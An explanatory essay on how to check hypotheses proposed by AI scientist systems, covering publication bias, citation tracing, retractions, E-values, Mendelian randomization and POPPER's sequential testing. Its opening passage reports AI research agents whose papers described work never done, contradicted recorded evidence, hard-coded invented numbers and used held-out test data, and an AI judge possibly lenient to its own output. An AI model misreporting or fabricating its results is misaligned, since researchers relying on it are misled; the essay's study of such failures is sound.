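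None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90, the paper didn't match its own code or planned method. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 described work that the agent had never done. Only two papers contained results invented outright, which were numbers typed into the code and presented as if the program had computed them. In 23 papers, the agent developed its method using data it was supposed to save for the final test, which can make a useless method look successful.

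Such errors can arise without an agent making anything up. In one case, an agent planned to run four methods under two settings but scheduled them under only one. It then used the faulty schedule to write a program to check its progress. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four of the planned runs had never taken place.

The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it broke a single integrity condition. But 104 papers would still fail if each were allowed to break a tenth of the conditions. A bigger problem is that the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the agents being tested. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers, compared with six and four from the next best agents. GPT-6 Astra may be the best agent, or it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The test also didn't include human papers, some of which would surely fail too.

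Scientists supplied the ideas, so the 84% failure rate does not measure how often AI-generated hypotheses are false. It does weaken the argument that experiments will sort good hypotheses from bad, at least when the agent that proposes a hypothesis also reports on the experiment. The overall rate is a poor guide to what the best system can do, because results varied widely between agents and six of the nine had no papers pass.

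### Why nobody can compute a failure rate

The published results don't show what share of these systems' hypotheses are spurious, because developers report successes without giving the total number of attempts.

In Co-Scientist's first leukaemia test, one of the better-documented cases, oncologists picked five drugs from a list of 30, and three worked. Nobody tested the other 25. Even if we treat the laboratory results as final, anywhere from 3 (10%) to 28 (93%) of the 30 drugs could work. The 60% success rate applies only to the drugs the oncologists picked, and they may have picked well. We also don't know how many of five drugs would have worked if the oncologists had chosen them without Co-Scientist.

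Another problem is that the systems were run on more questions than the papers report test results for. Gottweis and colleagues measured Co-Scientist's ratings of its own hypotheses on 203 research goals but report laboratory tests in only three areas of biomedicine, though most of those goals were probably never meant for the laboratory. Ghareeb and colleagues had Robin propose treatments for ten more diseases but report experiments on only one disease. Mitchener and colleagues mention that preliminary runs for three of their seven discoveries gave different results depending on how they prepared the data, but they don't show those results.

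Developers sometimes report failures. Gottweis and colleagues, for example, name the drugs that did little and the combinations that weren't synergistic. But projects in which nothing worked rarely become papers. Suppose 100 laboratories each tested five false hypotheses at a 5% false-positive rate. Each laboratory would have a 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, chance of getting at least one positive result. About 23 laboratories would then have a success to announce, and if the other 77 published nothing, the systems would seem to work every time.

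Announcements of how AI-generated hypotheses fared in tests are subject to publication bias, which also makes the existing literature a poor guide for the systems. These announcements then become part of the literature that later systems use.

Papers can report the number of attempts. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (2026) describes using Claude to design proteins that attach to chosen targets. Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. These figures provide a failure rate and a baseline for comparison. *FARS* (2026), a paper about an automated research system, counts 166 generated papers on 67 topics, but that total leaves out any hypotheses the system dropped before writing.

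### A record that would settle it

To compute a failure rate, developers would need to keep a public record of every proposal, including those that nobody tests. AI scientist systems make this easier than it would be for people, who don't write down every idea they have. Co-Scientist, for instance, already stores its progress in a persistent memory as it works. For each proposal, the record should contain:

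- the question, the version of the system and the number of runs
- the exact prediction, including its direction, and the proposal's rank
- the papers and data behind it, and any earlier work that proposed the same thing
- who decided whether to test it, and why
- the result of every test, or a note that there was none

Developers would have to publish the predictions before testing began, so that nobody could drop the failures or reword a prediction to fit the result. The FDA's registration rule does this for drug trials, and it let researchers discover what was missing from the published antidepressant trials.

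Estimating a system's success rate would require both a record and tests of a random sample of the proposals that experts pass over, because experts will usually test the ones they like best. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals. Experts test 50 and get positive results for 20, or 40%. Laboratories then test a random 100 of the other 950 and get positive results for five, or 5%. At that rate, testing all 950 would give about 47.5 positives, so the estimated rate for the whole list is (20 + 47.5) ÷ 1,000, or 6.75%, far below the 40% that a paper about the experts' choices would report.

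Some of those positives would be false. If m is the share of tests that are positive, and the tests have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the share of hypotheses that are true is

t = (m − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05)

This gives 2.3% for the whole list, 47% for the experts' choices, and zero for the proposals they passed over, whose 5% positive rate is what false hypotheses alone would produce. In this example, the system's list is nearly all wrong, but experts can still use it to find good hypotheses, so a developer who reported only one of these figures would mislead readers.

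The random sample should be larger than 100 in practice. Estimating a success rate to within five percentage points takes up to about 385 tests, and more if we want separate figures for different fields. Laboratories should also test hypotheses that experts proposed without the system, since a 47% success rate is impressive only if the experts' rate is lower.

These tests would measure the share of hypotheses that are false, which can differ from the share that rest on spurious links. A hypothesis can be false even if both links behind it are sound, or true despite a spurious link. Counting the spurious links would require checking the evidence in the papers behind each hypothesis.

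## Checks on the published evidence behind a hypothesis

Reading the papers behind a hypothesis usually costs much less than running an experiment, and it can show that a link has little support before anyone tests it. Different checks catch different errors, so a link that passes one may still fail another.

### Tracing a claim to its data

Tracing a claim means following its citations back to the original sources. If any of those sources reports an experiment that supports the claim, the link has at least some evidence behind it. The link is a citation artifact if every source either states the claim without data or doesn't contain it.

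The first step is to check the papers the AI system itself cites. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study of seven language models in which the cited sources failed to fully support 50–90% of the responses. The check needs to cover whether each cited paper is relevant, as well as whether it exists. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saglain (2026) asked two small Gemini models to judge biomedical claims and cite papers from memory. Of the 335 papers they cited, 327 existed, but another model judged only three of them relevant. One paper cited for a claim about immune signals was about "the proper eyeglasses for children".

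People misquote papers too. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) defines seven kinds of error, including reversing a finding, stating it too broadly and citing a paper that contains no support for the claim. The chance of an error grows with each citation in a chain. If one citation in ten had a serious error, a chain of three would have a 0.9³ ≈ 73% chance of having none.

The reader therefore has to open each paper in the chain. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg describes a study that found no beta amyloid in three of five patients with the muscle disease, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim about beta amyloid. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

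Even a citation chain that ends in data may not support the claim. Puy and colleagues looked for the source of the claim that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops. The earliest primary source they found was a forecast that 40% of the grain supply in 2000 would need to come from irrigated land. The most-cited source, a United Nations database, has grain figures for only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and has repeated the same values since 1995.

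This work is slow. Puy and colleagues had to check more than 6,800 search results for the two irrigation claims, and 11% of the citation paths ended in documents they couldn't obtain. Automated tools are much cheaper. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first rewrites the claim to isolate the part the citation should support. It then picks up to ten relevant sentences from the cited paper and labels the citation accurate, a minor error or a major error. At about 1.2 US cents per citation, checking all 675 citations in Greenberg's network would cost about $8.

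The tool makes many mistakes, though. On 144 test citations, its best macro F1 was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of real cases found, and macro F1 averages it over the three labels. Even when people prepared the claims and picked out the evidence, the best score was only 0.75. He and colleagues intend the tool to flag citations for experts to review, which seems the right use.

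### Counting datasets instead of papers

Tracing often shows that many papers rest on a few datasets. Suppose a hypothesis starts with odds of 1 to 9, a 10% chance of being true, and each independent source of evidence triples the odds. After n sources, the odds are

3ⁿ ÷ 9

Ten independent papers give odds of 59,049 ÷ 9, or 6,561 to 1, which is near certainty. But if the ten papers all analyse the same two datasets, they count as only two independent sources, and the odds fall to 9 ÷ 9, or 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

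| Independent datasets behind ten papers | Probability that the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 10 | 99.98% |

A program that counts papers would give every row the same score. The error is larger for a chain of links. If the A–B and B–C links each rest on ten papers that use only two datasets, the chance that both links are sound is 25%, assuming they are independent, but the program would rate both as nearly certain.

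The calculation is a little too strict, because a second analysis of the same data can catch a mistake in the first, though it provides less evidence than new data would. *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews* (Lunny, Pieper and colleagues, 2021) warns that counting one result several times overstates the sample size and makes the combined result look too precise.

Researchers who compare reviews of the same topic measure this overlap with the "corrected covered area". If c reviews include r distinct studies, and those studies appear N times in total, it is

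(N − r) ÷ (rc − r)

The result is 0 if no study appears twice and 1 if every review includes every study. *Prevalence of perinatal depression in Ethiopia* covers eight reviews, which include 28 distinct studies a total of 78 times. The overlap is 50 ÷ 196, or 25.5%, which counts as very high. *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation and adoption of computerised clinical decision* found an overlap of only 0.6% among 30 reviews with 721 distinct studies.

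*Effects of Exercise Interventions on Peripheral Brain-Derived Neurotrophic Factor* points out that a low figure doesn't prove the evidence is independent. The formula treats each paper as a separate study. It would count the six papers linking the "oxidative balance score" to kidney disease as six studies, although all six use the NHANES survey. To catch this, a reader or program has to find out where each paper got its data. That takes a few minutes when the methods section names a public survey, but may be impossible when one laboratory reports the same patients twice. Two of the four supportive papers in Greenberg's network probably reported the same patients in this way, and neither cited the other.

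Knowing who wrote the papers also helps, since claims with independent support matched the results of the robotic experiments more often. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) presents a free tool that sorts citations by whether they come from co-authors, colleagues or independent researchers. However, independent researchers can still use the same survey data.

### Finding published papers that disagree

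Tracing citations leads only to papers that authors chose to cite, so it would miss the six critical papers that most authors in Greenberg's network ignored. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in studies of surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. Among 51 follow-up studies and the papers they cited, an article questioning whether the surgery works received only two citations.

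One way to find such papers is to look at how later authors cite the original claim. The commercial tool scite labels each citation as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the earlier work. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index* (2023), Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown compared scite's labels with their own for 98 citations.

| Label | scite | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
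| Supporting | 2 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 |

The tool missed all 17 contrasting citations. These came from systematic reviews that cited retracted papers, an unusual sample, and newer tools may do better. But even an accurate "contrasting" label isn't always evidence that the earlier finding was wrong. For example, *Citing Less Critically* (2026) defines the term to include citations of a method that the citing paper improves on.

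A tool can also search directly for contrary evidence, which works even if no one has cited the claim. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 contest that included this task. Each system received a sentence answering a medical question and had to find up to three papers that supported it and up to three that contradicted it.

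*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that entered the contest, reports the results. The best systems scored an F1 of about 68 out of 100 for finding supporting papers, but the highest score for finding contradicting papers was 15.7. Human assessors checked eight of the entries. In the best of these, about 8% of the supposed contradictions were real, and three entries found none. Some of the sentences may have had no contradicting paper to find, but the gap between the supporting and contradicting scores is still very large.

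Many search tools convert each text into a list of numbers that mostly reflects its topic, so they can't easily distinguish "drug A raises B" from "drug A does not raise B". Sahoo and colleagues added phrases such as "fails to show" to the queries for a search of this kind, and it did worse on their development data than any of their other methods. An ordinary keyword search worked much better when they kept only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of". This filter would still miss a paper that contradicts the claim without using a negative word, such as one reporting that B fell.

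Models judge claims fairly well once they have the right abstract. In Saglain's test, the two models judged 62% of 100 claims correctly when they had to search for evidence, and 79–86% when given the relevant abstracts. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best macro F1 of 0.82 on a similar task. A much weaker model in the same study tended to answer "support" whenever the claim and the abstract shared keywords, even if the abstract contradicted the claim.

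More persistent searching might help. Saglain's models could search four times per claim but stopped after one search on more than half of the claims. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) instructs its agent to look for contradictory evidence if its first searches find only support. For now, a system's report that it found no contrary papers is very weak evidence that none exist.

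### Searching for unpublished results

Checking for publication bias requires a search outside the journals. Trial registries list studies when they begin, before anyone knows the result, so a reader can look for trials that finished but were never published. The reader can also compare a trial's registered outcome with the published one to check whether the authors switched outcomes.

A few missing results can matter a lot. Suppose the odds that a drug works are 1 to 10, and each trial has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. One published positive result raises the probability to about 62%. A null result multiplies the odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. If the reader finds two unpublished null trials, the odds become

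(1 ÷ 10) × 16 × 0.21² ≈ 0.07

or a probability of about 7%. A registry entry with no results is harder to interpret, and the reader may have to write to the investigators. *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery* recommends searching study protocols and conference proceedings as well.

This check works best for clinical trials. Most experiments on cells and animals, and most analyses of existing data, are never registered, yet many links in a knowledge graph come from them. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that fewer than 2% of articles on animal models of stroke, or on markers that predict how a disease will progress, report null findings.

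Registered reports are more useful here because the journal commits to publishing a study before the results are known, so a null result can't lead to rejection. A reader could give these papers more weight, though the format doesn't suit every kind of research. Searching collections of null results also takes little time. The preprint server bioRxiv has a section for contradictory results, and *Reframing “disappointing” data at Life Science Alliance* (Fessenden, 2026) introduces a set of null studies in that journal. But Curry and colleagues note that preprint servers and data repositories still underrepresent null findings.

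### Estimating how many results are missing

If the missing studies can't be found, statisticians can sometimes use the published ones to estimate how much the missing ones would change the overall result. A funnel plot shows each study's result against its standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance. Large studies should cluster near the true effect, while small ones should scatter widely on both sides. If journals rejected the small studies that found nothing, one side of the scatter will have fewer points.

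A simple correction fits a straight line through the points:

effect = a + b × standard error

The intercept a estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. For example, suppose small studies with a standard error of 0.4 find an average effect of 0.9, and large studies with a standard error of 0.1 find 0.3. The slope b is (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ (0.4 − 0.1) = 2, so a is 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. This corrected effect is much smaller than either group's average.

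Selection models estimate how much more likely journals are to publish significant results than non-significant ones. Suppose a field has published 40 significant results and 10 non-significant ones, and the model estimates that journals published every significant result but only a fifth of the others. The field then produced about 50 non-significant results, so about 44% of all its studies (40 of 90) found a significant effect, compared with 80% of the published ones. The model estimates the publication rate by comparing the published results with the distribution assumed to occur without selection, and measuring the shortage of results that just missed significance.

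Both methods need many studies. Even without publication bias, three small studies will all land above the true effect one time in eight by chance, which looks just like a funnel plot with half its studies missing. A common rule is to have at least ten studies before testing a funnel plot for asymmetry. Most links have far fewer. Of the drug-gene claims that Danchev and colleagues examined, 89% had only one paper.

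A funnel plot can also be asymmetric for reasons other than publication bias. Small trials may enrol sicker patients who benefit more from the treatment, in which case correcting for the asymmetry would remove a real effect. The calculations take minutes, but someone first has to extract effect sizes and standard errors from the papers, because most knowledge graphs don't record them.

### Checking for retractions

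Retractions are the easiest problem to check for, because a program can look up every cited paper in the Retraction Watch database or in Crossref, a registry of publications. Chauhan proposes a score for how well an AI scientist system does this:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations that support a claim)

If the output has no supporting citations, the denominator is 1. Suppose a system cites 20 papers in support of a hypothesis and journals have retracted three of them. If the system warns the reader about one, two retracted papers remain without a warning, so R is 1 − 2 ÷ 20 = 0.90. Mentioning a retracted paper as part of a topic's history doesn't lower the score.

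Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998, because retractions are rare. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the system checks for them. At that rate, a system that never checks would still get a perfect score on about 95% of proposals with 25 citations each (0.998^25). The score is more informative on contested topics or those with a history of fraud. If journals have retracted one in ten papers on a topic, a system that never checks would score about 0.90, while one that checks could score 1.

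A proposal that cites nothing also gets a perfect score of 1, and a system can raise its score by adding supporting citations. R weights all citations equally, so one retracted paper out of 25 gives an R of 0.96, even if that paper is the only evidence for the A–B link. A better check would remove the retracted papers, along with any that depend on them, and see whether each link still has support. This check would still miss unreliable papers that journals never retract, such as most of those with fabricated references in Topaz's audit.

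### Making failed tests easier to find

Chauhan also proposes databases of null results that AI scientist systems could search. Each entry would contain the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size with its confidence interval, and links to the source and any preregistration. The confidence interval is especially important because an entry that recorded only "no effect" could lead a system to reject a true hypothesis after one faulty experiment. Curry and colleagues point out that researchers often drop a failing project before checking it as carefully as they would a success.

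Systems would also come with a "corpus card" describing the papers behind them. The card would list the sources, the date of the latest papers, how the developers handled retractions, and whether papers written by AI could enter the collection. It would also give the null-result coverage:

coverage = negative, null, failed or contradicted claims ÷ all empirical claims in the collection

Chauhan's example card, for an imaginary chemistry system, gives a coverage of 8%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests actually failed. Of the 77 antidepressant trials that reached journals, 15 looked negative, so a collection of those papers would have a coverage of 19%. The card would not show that the FDA considered half of all the trials negative or questionable. A collection's overall coverage could also hide a topic that has no null results. The card would still be easy to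 produce, and its entry on AI-written papers would help readers judge whether a system might be citing other systems' output as independent evidence.

Neither proposal works unless researchers report their null results. Curry and colleagues, in PLOS Biology, ask funders to require reports on every outcome of the work they fund, and suggest piloting one-page summaries of null results. They also ask journals to state publicly that they welcome sound null studies. According to a US government analysis they cite, 180 of 215 neuroscience journals don't explicitly welcome null studies, and only 14 appear to accept them without extra conditions.

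They acknowledge that earlier efforts were "fragmentary and largely unsuccessful". They also mention critics who think the problem is less serious, partly because false positives tend to fail under later scrutiny. That is a fair point about claims that many teams test, but a claim supported by only one paper may never get that scrutiny. New reporting rules would also do little to recover null results that researchers have already discarded.

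### Errors that leave no trace in the record

None of these checks can recover an experiment that nobody recorded. If a laboratory tested a hypothesis, found nothing and threw away its notes, there is no paper or registry entry to find. A funnel plot might suggest that some results are missing, but it can't identify them.

The checks also can't detect a confounder that every study shares. The case that estrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease included a pooled analysis of 14 epidemiological studies. Suppose all 14 used separate data, none had been retracted and no null results were missing. If the hypothesis started at odds of 1 to 9 and each study tripled them, the final odds would be more than 500,000 to 1 in its favor. But if women who took estrogen were healthier to begin with in every study, all 14 would be biased in the same way, and together they would be little better evidence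 than one. Nothing in their citations or publication history would reveal this bias, and it took a trial that assigned the pills at random to do so.

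## Tests of the hypothesis against data

Detecting a confounder that every study shares takes data, but existing data are often enough. The easiest check is a single calculation on a published result. Looking up genetic data or reanalysing patient records takes more work, and running a new experiment takes the most.

### How strong a confounder would have to be

Suppose an observational study finds that people who take a drug get a disease half as often as people who don't. Some unmeasured difference between the groups might explain this. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* to assess that possibility. The E-value is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to fully explain the result, after adjusting for the confounders the study measured.

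If a confounder is a times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of disease by b, it can produce a risk ratio of at most ab ÷ (a + b − 1). Setting a and b both equal to E and solving gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the observed risk ratio. Ratios below 1 have to be inverted first, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains, so a halved risk counts as a ratio of 2. Its E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41.

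The randomized trial found more dementia among women on hormones, with a hazard ratio of 1.76 for its two arms combined, whereas the pooled observational studies of estrogen suggested a halved risk of Alzheimer's disease. For poor health alone to explain the observational result, it would have to be 3.41 times as common among women who didn't take estrogen and multiply the risk of Alzheimer's by 3.41. Even then, every woman not on estrogen would have to be in poor health, compared with 29% of those taking it. These requirements made the association look hard to explain away.

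The E-value can mislead partly because it describes a single confounder. Women on estrogen may have been healthier, richer and better educated. Three independent confounders, each with associations of about 1.85, could together halve the apparent risk in the worst case. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, warn that even a large E-value is weak evidence of causation when several confounders are unmeasured. If three or four important ones are unmeasured, they think researchers probably need different data.

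The point estimate alone can also be too optimistic. *Systemic medications and dementia risk* gives another pooled result from the older studies, a risk ratio of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82). The E-value is 2.40 for the estimate but only 1.74 for the confidence limit nearest to no effect. VanderWeele and Mathur recommend reporting both. In a sample of 87 papers that used E-values, 33 reported only the E-value for the estimate, and only 34 named a specific confounder that might be missing.

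Confounding may not fully explain the estrogen result, though. It would have to shift the risk ratio by a factor of 3.52, which corresponds to an E-value of 6.5, to turn a true 76% increase in risk into an apparent halving. It seems likely that several biases acted together, or that the trial, which enrolled only women aged 65 or older, measured a somewhat different effect from the earlier studies.

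The E-value works better for very large effects. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) traces this kind of reasoning to 1959, when Cornfield and colleagues used it against the statistician Ronald Fisher's suggestion that people's constitution, not a causal effect of smoking, explains the association between smoking and lung cancer. If smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, the E-value is about 19.5, and it is hard to think of a trait that strongly linked to both smoking and lung cancer.

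### Using genes as a natural experiment

Mendelian randomization uses genetic differences between people to test for a causal effect. Children inherit gene variants from their parents more or less at random, so variants that raise the level of a substance B divide people into groups much as a randomized trial would. If B causes disease C, people with those variants should get C more often. The disease can't change the genes a person was born with, so the method also rules out C causing B as the explanation.

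Burgess, Woolf and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization*, set out three assumptions about the variants:

- They predict the exposure B.
- They have no link to the outcome C through a confounder, such as ancestry.
- They affect C only through B.

Only the first can be verified from data. The others need biological knowledge, although statistical checks can support them. The size of the effect comes from a division:

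effect of B on C = effect of the variant on C ÷ effect of the variant on B

Suppose a genetic variant lowers drinking by two drinks a week and blood pressure by 1 unit. The estimated effect of each weekly drink is then a 0.5-unit rise in blood pressure. If half of the drop came from some other action of the variant, the true effect would be 0.25 units, and the estimate would be twice as large as it should be.

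Some exposures can't meet these assumptions. For example, Burgess and colleagues note that gene variants might predict chopstick use in a Western population, but they would mostly reflect ancestry and culture. They make similar objections to studies of air pollution, where the variants probably reflect social status, and of gut microbes, where the known ones affect many other things.

Even a good genetic variant can point to the wrong cause. Variants near the gene IL6R alter an inflammatory signal, which changes the level of C-reactive protein in the blood. Burgess and colleagues think the signal affects heart disease and the protein probably doesn't. Researchers who used the variants as a measure of C-reactive protein would conclude that a drug should lower the protein, but that might not help the heart. An ABC program could make the same mistake, since the protein is linked to both the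 signal and the disease.

A null result can be more informative than a positive one, because the usual biases are more likely to create an effect than to hide one. Burgess and colleagues consider a true null likely when a large analysis with many variants and enough power finds no effect. But genes act over a lifetime, so a genetic result may not predict the effect of a pill that someone starts at 65.

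These analyses can now take minutes, which has created a problem much like the one with health surveys. *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies* (Hemani, Stender and colleagues, 2025) counted about 16,000 papers by mid-2025 and judged that most of the latest hundred or so showed signs of low quality. Searches per user on one popular platform had also risen sharply, which suggests that people were trying many pairs of exposure and outcome and keeping the positive ones. *Investigating the transparency of reporting in two-sample summary data Mendelian randomization studies* found that only 31% of 87 papers gave enough detail to assess confounding between the variants and the outcome.

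A published Mendelian randomization result is therefore subject to publication bias too. Looking up a link in open databases is safer than searching journals, because researchers have already run a large share of the possible analyses and put the results there.

### What genetic support is worth

Drug development gives a rough measure of how useful genetic evidence is. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) matched 29,476 drug target and disease pairs with genetic studies of similar diseases. They estimate that drug mechanisms with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from a first clinical trial to the market as those without it. The figure was 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene.

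About 10% of clinical programmes succeed. If 5% of programmes have genetic support and those are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the rest, the success rate is about 24% with support and 9.3% without it. Genetic support is therefore a good reason to move a hypothesis up the list, but a lack of support is hardly a reason to reject one. Support multiplies the odds of success by about 3, whereas a positive result from an experiment with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16.

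Most genetic associations don't lead to a drug. In type 2 diabetes, marketed drugs act on 4 of the 19 genes with single-gene evidence and on 7 of the 862 genes found by genome-wide studies of common variants, including the same 4. Minikel and colleagues also ignored whether a variant increased or decreased a gene's activity, because most datasets don't record it. Their figure of 2.6 therefore reflects whether a gene matters to a disease, but a drug must also change the gene's activity in the right direction to help a patient.

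The comparison is mostly retrospective, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that choosing targets by genetics may not improve success as much in future. However, King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that the advantage held prospectively for single-gene evidence. This is better evidence than most rankings of hypotheses have, because it compares predictions with patient outcomes.

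### Testing for an effect that shouldn't exist

A negative control repeats an analysis on something the treatment can't affect. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) write that a negative-control outcome must not be caused by the treatment and must share the confounders of the real outcome. If the treatment appears to affect it, the analysis is probably biased. Researchers can also keep the real outcome and replace the treatment with one that couldn't have caused it.

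A researcher could have checked whether women taking estrogen also died less often in road accidents. Estrogen is unlikely to prevent those deaths, so a difference would suggest that the women taking it were more careful or better off. If there was no difference, another confounder, such as blood pressure, could still explain the result for Alzheimer's.

The hardest part of choosing a negative control is finding one that shares the right confounders. *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC* compares drugs for advanced liver cancer and uses knee osteoarthritis as its negative control, because the drugs aren't expected to affect it. However, doctors may choose between the drugs based on how badly damaged a patient's liver is, which affects survival but probably not knee osteoarthritis. Finding no difference in osteoarthritis would then be only weak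 evidence that confounding hasn't biased the survival comparison.

Research on alcohol has a better control, because women in East Asia drink much less than men. A gene variant that affects health only by changing how much people drink should therefore have little effect in these women. Burgess and colleagues report that variants related to alcohol predicted oesophageal cancer and blood pressure in men but not in women. If the variants had affected health by a route other than drinking, the associations should usually have appeared in women too.

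With enough controls, researchers can also correct p-values. Suppose 40 drugs that don't cause a disease nevertheless show an average risk ratio of 1.22, or 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A new drug has a risk ratio of 1.49, or 0.4 on that scale, with a standard error of 0.15. Its ordinary p-value is 0.008. Measured against the controls, its score is

(0.4 − 0.2) ÷ √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.94

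and the p-value rises to about 0.35. This correction assumes that the new drug's bias resembles that of the controls. *Negative controls* adds that two opposite biases can cancel out, so that a control looks clean when the main result isn't, and that a control can also fail because of measurement errors that don't affect the main result.

### Repeated testing by agents

An AI agent can run so many analyses that some will produce significant results by chance. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that tests two thousand hypotheses overnight. At the usual 5% threshold, about 100 would look significant even if all were false.

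An agent can also try many analyses of a single hypothesis. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same NHANES survey data. They told one to find that higher vitamin D is associated with less depression and the other to find no relationship. Both agents could use only analyses an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), while the second found a difference close to zero (p = 0.855).

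These results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The scale has 27 points, so both results are compatible with an effect too small to matter. But a knowledge graph could record a link from one paper and no link from the other.

### Multiplying evidence with POPPER

POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, is meant to test a hypothesis repeatedly without raising the risk of a false positive. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how it works:

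1. A language model derives something measurable that should show no effect if the hypothesis is false.
2. Another model call checks whether this implication is relevant and rejects it if not.
3. An agent writes code to test the implication on existing data and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones.
5. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches a threshold, and otherwise tries another test until it runs out of attempts.

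An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is unrelated to the E-value for confounding. It resembles the payout from a $1 bet against the null at fair or worse odds, and multiplying e-values is like betting the whole payout again on the next test. If the null is true, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, no matter when testing stops.

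One conversion from p-values is

e = 0.5 ÷ √p

P-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 become 5, 2.5 and 2.5, and their product, about 31, passes the threshold. If the last p-value had been 0.5, the product would have been only 8.8, so an unsuccessful test counts against the hypothesis. An agent that instead stopped at its first p-value below 0.05 would have a 23% chance of a false positive in five independent tries.

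Huang and colleagues used a 10% error rate, which corresponds to a threshold of 10. They measured false positives by shuffling the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained. Power is the share of supposedly true hypotheses that the system accepted. The table also gives the false-positive rates without the relevance check, and with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values.

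| Hypotheses tested | False positives: POPPER | No relevance check | Fisher's method | Power: POPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings in six fields | 10.3% | 13.4% | 31.1% | 64% |
| Genes that regulate interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 34.0% | 26.4% | 58% |
| Genes that regulate interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 30.0% | 17.3% | 59% |

POPPER's error rates are close to or below the target, and its power is fairly high, but the results depend on the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the false-positive rate for interleukin-2 was 78%. Nine human experts did about as well as POPPER and took nearly ten times as long, but they worked on only 18 hypotheses, too few for a precise comparison.

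### When POPPER's guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if every implication would show no effect when the hypothesis is false. One of Huang and colleagues' examples seems to violate this condition. To test whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, POPPER checked whether its activity correlates with that of related genes across tissues, and got a p-value of 0.0088. Because ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active in T cells, a type of immune cell, differences in T-cell numbers between tissues would produce a correlation even if neither gene affected the other. ZAP70 counts as a true regulator in the benchmark, so POPPER reached the right answer, but the same test could also favour many T-cell genes that aren't regulators.

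The relevance check doesn't reliably catch such cases. It rated about 85% of proposed tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters. An agent can also run a different test from the one it planned. In a false positive involving the gene RAB39A, the agent planned to look for variants that affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. It instead found variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in one kind of white blood cell, and reported a tiny p-value that had no bearing on the hypothesis.

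A shared confounder causes a worse failure. Suppose vitamin D has no effect on mood, but people with better diets have more vitamin D, less depression, better sleep and fewer prescriptions for antidepressants. An agent could test vitamin D's link to each of the last three as a separate implication of the hypothesis that vitamin D improves mood. If each test gave a p-value of 0.01, equivalent to an e-value of 5, the combined e-value would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and further tests would add to the apparent evidence for a false hypothesis. Huang and colleagues' error rates don't measure this risk, because shuffling the columns removes confounded correlations along with causal ones.

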